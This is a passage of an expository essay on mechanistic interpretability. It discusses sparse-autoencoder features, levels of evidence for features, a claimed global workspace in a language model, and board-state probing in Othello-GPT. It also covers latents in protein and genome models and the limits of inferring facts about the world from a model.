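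The strong hypothesis has trouble with variables that have no counterpart in the text. A program that repeats a step five times may count the repetitions, and a network could do the same. A latent that tracked the count would have a clear function, but the passages that activated it might have nothing obvious in common. A person reading them would probably call the latent uninterpretable, although it would make sense to someone who understood the procedure.

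A network may also have knowledge that no separate feature represents. Dennett made a similar point about beliefs in arguing against Fodor. In his example, a rival programmer says that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, although no line of the program states this rule. A language model could likewise have a goal without a separate feature for it, and a search for a "goal" feature would then find nothing.

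Larger dictionaries do not obviously solve these problems. If a model combines ten colours with ten shapes, 20 latents are enough to describe every combination, but a large dictionary could have a separate latent for each of the 100 combinations. With enough latents, an autoencoder could assign one to every passage in its training data and reconstruct each perfectly, but those latents would not explain how the model works.

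Features also seem hard to change separately. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested several concepts at once, including sentiment and tense. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and changing one latent often affected several concepts. This happened even in idealised settings. A clearly labelled latent can therefore affect concepts that its label does not cover.

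A defender of the hypothesis could broaden "feature" to include curves, subspaces and internal counters. The hypothesis would then fit much of this evidence, but it would rule out less and would no longer justify reading a dictionary one direction at a time. The narrower version seems unlikely to be true of language models in general, although it may be a good approximation for particular properties.

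### Six levels of claim

Many disagreements about features arise because people have different claims in mind. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels.

| Level | What a researcher claims about the feature |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder can use the activations to predict it better than a guess made without them |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read it to a stated accuracy |
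| Identification | The method has recovered the feature's own direction |
| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to |

Evidence for a higher-level description doesn't always show that the lower-level descriptions are correct. An autoencoder might learn the wrong directions and still reconstruct activations well enough to preserve a model's behaviour. That would support the claim that its reconstructions can replace the activations, but not that it has identified the model's features. Similarly, swapping the supposed carry in Llama changed its answers, but probably not through the steps in the proposed algorithm.

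None of the usual scores for sparse autoencoders tests identification. Probing supports accessibility, reconstruction bears on functional substitution, and editing bears on causal deployment. Experiments on synthetic data test identification directly, and comparing latents with references made independently of the model, such as biologists' annotations of proteins, can provide indirect evidence.

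Even evidence for causal deployment can be misleading. If researchers change a latent and replace the model's activations with the new reconstruction, they also remove everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and this loss could cause any change in behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how to avoid this by adding to the original activations only the difference the edit makes to the reconstruction. If D is the dictionary and the edit changes the latents' strengths from z to z′, the activations change from x to x + D(z′ − z).

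### A global workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic claimed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small set of a language model's representations works like the brain's global workspace, which makes selected information available for speech and reasoning. They found a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how strongly activations along that direction promote the word.

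There is evidence for representation and accessibility. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the directions for 9 and then 7 became active. The evidence for identification is weaker, since Gurnee and colleagues accept that there are more directions than dimensions and that the same activation can be decomposed in many ways. The claim does not include functional substitution, because these representations account for less than 10 per cent of the variance.

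Causal deployment has the best support. After researchers replaced the model's "Spanish" direction with its "French" one, the model gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, but it still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish. The swap was likely to change some of the model's output, because the method selects directions that promote words, but this does not explain why only some tasks changed.

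The evidence for mechanistic faithfulness is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted would improve its behaviour when nobody interrupted it, and it did. But Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". Ignition is the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace.

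## Models of a known world: board games, proteins and genomes

Researchers who find a latent in a language model seldom have an independent list of the features it could match. With a network trained on a game with fixed rules, they can work out the facts behind its data and compare them with its activations. Proteins and genomes fall in between, since biologists know many facts about them but far from all.

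### Reading a board from a list of moves

Two people play Othello on a grid of 64 squares, one with black discs and the other with white. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares in the order the players filled them, and learned to predict the next square. It never received the rules, the colours or a picture of the board.

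After training, the network's first choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It could not simply have memorised games, because a network trained only on games that began with three of Othello's four possible opening moves still chose an illegal move just 0.02 per cent of the time. But the network might have learned many associations between moves without representing a board.

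To look for a board, researchers need a bridge from moves to positions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this bridge as a convention that assigns each symbol to a square and a rule for updating the board after each move. Both are exact, so researchers know the true state of every square at every point in every game.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. Non-linear probes, which are small networks, got fewer than 2 per cent wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 25 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to recover, even if the probe itself computed some of it from traces of the moves.

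They then altered the activations until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and let the network finish its computation. If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They took as many of its top predictions as there were legal moves, and counted one error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors with the altered activations, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On altered boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

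This board is much less likely to be a parasite than the supposed carry in Llama. The program that found the carry adjusted its map until swaps produced the predicted answers. Li and colleagues fitted their probes only to read the board, yet changing the board inside the model still produced the right moves. They chose which layers to alter by what worked best, but that gave them far less freedom than the program had.

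### Black and white, or mine and theirs

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels, not because the network didn't represent the board along directions. A linear probe trained to classify each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") got almost every square right.

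| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A non-linear probe can work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot. Let m be +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = +1. A non-linear probe can compute this product, but a linear probe can only add multiples of m and t, and no such sum separates the two combinations with a product of +1 from the two with a product of −1.

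The size of the error fits this explanation. Over a full game, an average of about 34 of the 64 squares hold discs. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 17 squares, or 27 per cent of the board. Li and colleagues' linear probes had an error of 26.7 per cent on an untrained network and did only a little better on the trained one, so they had mostly learned where the discs were.

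The black and white labels were correct, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate them into "mine" and "yours". But the network did not represent the board in those terms, so a researcher who had tried only linear probes with the black and white labels could have wrongly concluded that it did not represent the board at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses of "feature", the component inside the network and the property that component represents. In Othello-GPT, the linear probes could use the right kind of component, a direction, but were trained on labels for the wrong property.

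Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation non-linear, but someone looking for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity, would call it linear.

Changing the labels until something fits is risky, because a free enough choice of map can match almost anything. Here there was good reason to change them, since the rules treat both colours alike and whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are where. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives the same argument for the new labels. Its linear probes were about as accurate, and worked even on a network with a single layer. Nanda and colleagues also tested the directions by adding them to the network's activations. When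 they changed the owner of a disc, the network made an average of 0.10 errors on the altered board, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left alone. When they erased a disc, it made 0.02, compared with 2.73.

The choice of coordinates can hide a structure in the same way. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions representing the board in the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no better than chance, but rotating each layer once raised it to 0.98. Aligning random directions in this way gave 0.68, so a fairly high similarity would have meant little without this baseline. They also found a single rotation for all the layers that turned activations for one game into activations for the other. When they applied it partway through the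 network, at any layer but the last, the network predicted the moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly, which random agreement between directions would not explain.

### A board or a set of local rules?

Researchers still disagree about what Othello-GPT has learned. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that they all learn the board layout, with very similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier work provided. The similarity shows that the result is not specific to one network, but seven networks trained on the same game could also have learned the same shortcut.

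The rival view is that the network applies many local rules. It has eight layers, so it cannot replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time. Instead, it seems to use local rules. In a single neuron, for example, researchers found a rule that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved at A4. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons in one later layer.

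Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons whose rules described one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a diagonal line of discs. For squares outside the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions with that pattern. It did so in only 8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of identifying it as legal.

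A network that follows local rules can still represent the board. In Marr's terms, both belong to the algorithmic level, where the board is a representation and the rules are the steps that compute or use it. It is harder to tell whether the network's board is useful for anything other than choosing the next move.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks rely on the board by training them further on small artificial tasks. For each task, they gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on some games with these labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board by different moves, and should often give different labels to games that reach different boards. On the first measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello and one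 with no earlier training both scored 0.70. On the second, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.62 and the one without earlier training scored 0.84.

The trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks of another type to output the whole board, many of the output boards contained mistakes but still had the same legal moves as the true board. They conclude that such a network often recovers "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

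This is good evidence that learning to predict moves does not make the whole board a natural basis for new tasks, but weaker evidence that the board is absent. Further training shows what a network learns most easily next, and its activations may contain more than that. A network that stores the board square by square might also give similar boards the same label, which would lower its second score even if its stored board were perfectly accurate.

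The network also seems to rely on the board less late in the game. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. By then most squares are full and the empty ones are more likely to be legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But altering the board after this point still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network probably uses both the board and some shortcuts. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves also increases during a game, reaching 7 per cent near the end.

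The training data matter too. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier study by Vafa's group, in which a network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. A network trained on random games did not have this problem. Experts avoid most legal moves, so a network can predict their games well without learning everything the rules allow.

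Chawla and colleagues provide the best evidence that the board represented in these networks is more than a by-product of one set of rules. They trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, including one in which players remove trapped discs instead of changing their colour. The directions found for one game's board worked nearly as well for altering the network's representation of the other's. This result would be unlikely if the networks had learned separate collections of rules with no shared board. On balance, networks trained on random games seem to represent the board and use it to choose moves, at least partly through local rules. It is much less clear that they can use it for other purposes.

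### Features in a protein model

Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggests that puzzles and games could make it easier to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has found the true components. Robert Huben and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in an early test on Othello-GPT, although later designs did better. In biology, researchers have to score latents against databases, which are less complete than the rules of a game.

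A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Meta trained the network ESM-2 to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of protein sequences. Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and compared the latents with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record binding sites, domains and other features of proteins. Their score combined precision (the share of a latent's active positions that have a given annotation) with recall (the share of the annotated regions that the latent picks out). They counted a score above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a match.

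In the version Simon and Zou released in 2024, they used a small ESM-2 model and 10,240 latents per layer. Up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched an annotation, and together they covered up to 143 different annotations. At most 46 of a layer's own neurons matched, covering 15 annotations. Simon and Zou took this difference as a sign of superposition. The gap is smaller as a proportion, because a layer has only 320 neurons: about 14 per cent of the neurons matched, compared with 25 per cent of the latents. The wider range of annotations is better evidence for the latents, though a larger dictionary also has more chances to match something.

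Simon and Zou also applied the method to a version of ESM-2 with scrambled weights. The latents still matched single amino acids, which anyone can read directly from the sequence, but they no longer matched more complex annotations. The complex matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned.

It is harder to rule out that matches between latents and binding sites depend on shared ancestry. Related proteins have similar sequences and usually bind similar molecules in the same place. A latent that responds to a family's sequences can therefore match its binding site even if ESM-2 represents nothing about binding. Curators also base many database entries on sequence similarity, extending what they know about one protein to its relatives. Such entries are not an independent check on a network trained on sequences, because a misleading resemblance could cause the same mistake in both. Removing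 similar sequences from the test helps only partly, because two related proteins can have the same binding site even if fewer than 30 per cent of their amino acids are identical.

Convergent evolution provides a better test. Chymotrypsin, a digestive enzyme, and subtilisin, a bacterial one, both cut proteins using the same three amino acids in nearly the same spatial arrangement. But they evolved separately, and the three amino acids come in a different order along each chain. If a latent were active on all three in both enzymes, but not on the same amino acids elsewhere, shared ancestry would be a poor explanation.

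### Features in a genome model

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on more than nine trillion letters. Its developers and Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on it and reported latents for the boundaries between exons and introns, for structural elements of the proteins that genes encode, and for prophages, viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. The prophage latent was also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store to recognise viruses.

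The latent may represent viral origin, but it could also respond to viral sequences from the training data, or to the layout of the region, since spacers lie between nearly identical repeats. Scrambling the spacers while leaving the repeats intact can help separate these explanations, because the latent should stop responding if it depends on viral sequences but not if it depends on the layout. Researchers would need to test the latent on prophages from families absent from the training data to find out whether it responds to more than relatives of known viruses.

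Simple statistics can also reproduce some of these features. Cells read the coding parts of a gene three letters at a time, which gives those parts a statistical pattern that repeats every three letters. A short calculation can detect this pattern, and even an untrained network might preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to find. Kirill Vishniakov and colleagues compared several earlier genome models with untrained networks of the same design. After both were trained on a particular task, the networks that had started untrained often did about as well as the genome models. The study did not test Evo 2's latents.

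As in Othello, a score also depends on which concepts the ground-truth labels use. "Gene" has several molecular definitions, and most databases mark a gene's transcribed sequence but not its distant control sequences. A latent that responded to both would lose precision for every control sequence it picked out, although it might match how genes work more closely than the database does.

### The selection problem

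Even in the layer with the most matches, about three quarters of Simon and Zou's latents matched nothing in Swiss-Prot. Some of these may represent properties that biologists have not yet described, which would make them the most valuable. Others may be mixtures of features or accidents of training. Researchers cannot use Swiss-Prot to tell these cases apart, because it contains only features that biologists already know.

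The success rate for known features is also a poor guide to the rate for unknown ones. Biologists tend to discover common, conspicuous properties first, such as a binding site that hardly changes between species. A network probably learns these most easily too, so latents that match them may be more reliable than latents that match no known property.

The usual scoring can even count a discovery as a mistake. Suppose 100 proteins contain a certain site but the database lists only 80 of them. A perfect latent, active at the site in all 100 and nowhere else, has a precision of only 80 per cent when measured against the database. Another latent, active on the same 80 proteins and on 20 that lack the site, gets the same score. To tell the two apart, someone has to check whether the unlisted proteins on which each latent is active contain the site.

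Researchers could also check latents against later experiments. CAFA, a long-running competition in predicting what proteins do, collects predictions and scores them against experimental results published later. Researchers could similarly label latents using an old copy of a database, then see how many of the latents' apparent mistakes later experiments show to be correct. This would estimate how often a latent is right about a protein that the database doesn't list as having the property. It would not help with latents for properties that nobody thinks to measure.

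### From the model to the world

Hu and colleagues distinguish discovering how a network works from using the network to learn about the subject of its training data. The first does not guarantee the second, because a network can predict its data by a process quite different from the one that produced them. They therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, which researchers must test with evidence from outside the model.

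Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula was different for each sample of solar systems and never matched Newton's law, in which the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. In one sample, the formula used only one of the masses and ignored the distance. So even a correct account of how this network predicts forces would be wrong about gravity.

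Few well-documented cases go beyond matching known annotations. Two that do are a missing protein annotation and a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease, but neither has involved a bench experiment on the proposed feature.

In the first case, Simon and Zou found a latent for the Nudix box, a short pattern of amino acids in a family of enzymes. The latent was active on a bacterial protein whose Swiss-Prot entry did not list the pattern, although another database, InterPro, did. This confirms that the Swiss-Prot entry was incomplete, but it is not a new biological fact. The confirmation is also only partly independent, because InterPro too identifies such patterns from the sequence.

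The second case is a model trained on fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood. Goodfire and the company Prima Mente reported in January 2026 that it detected Alzheimer's disease largely from the lengths of the fragments. They built a simple classifier from this finding, and it also worked on a separate group of people. This is stronger evidence than a match with a database, because it involves new data and does not need the original model. However, the way a clinic handles blood samples can also change fragment lengths, so it matters whether clinics handled the samples from patients and healthy people the same way.

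A lab test on a protein could start with a latent that seems to mark an unknown binding site. Researchers would change the amino acids where the latent is most active and measure whether the protein still binds its target molecule. They would also need to change other amino acids that have varied equally little during evolution, because changing almost any of these tends to damage a protein. If both sets of changes reduced binding equally, the experiment would show that the marked positions matter, but not that they form a binding site.
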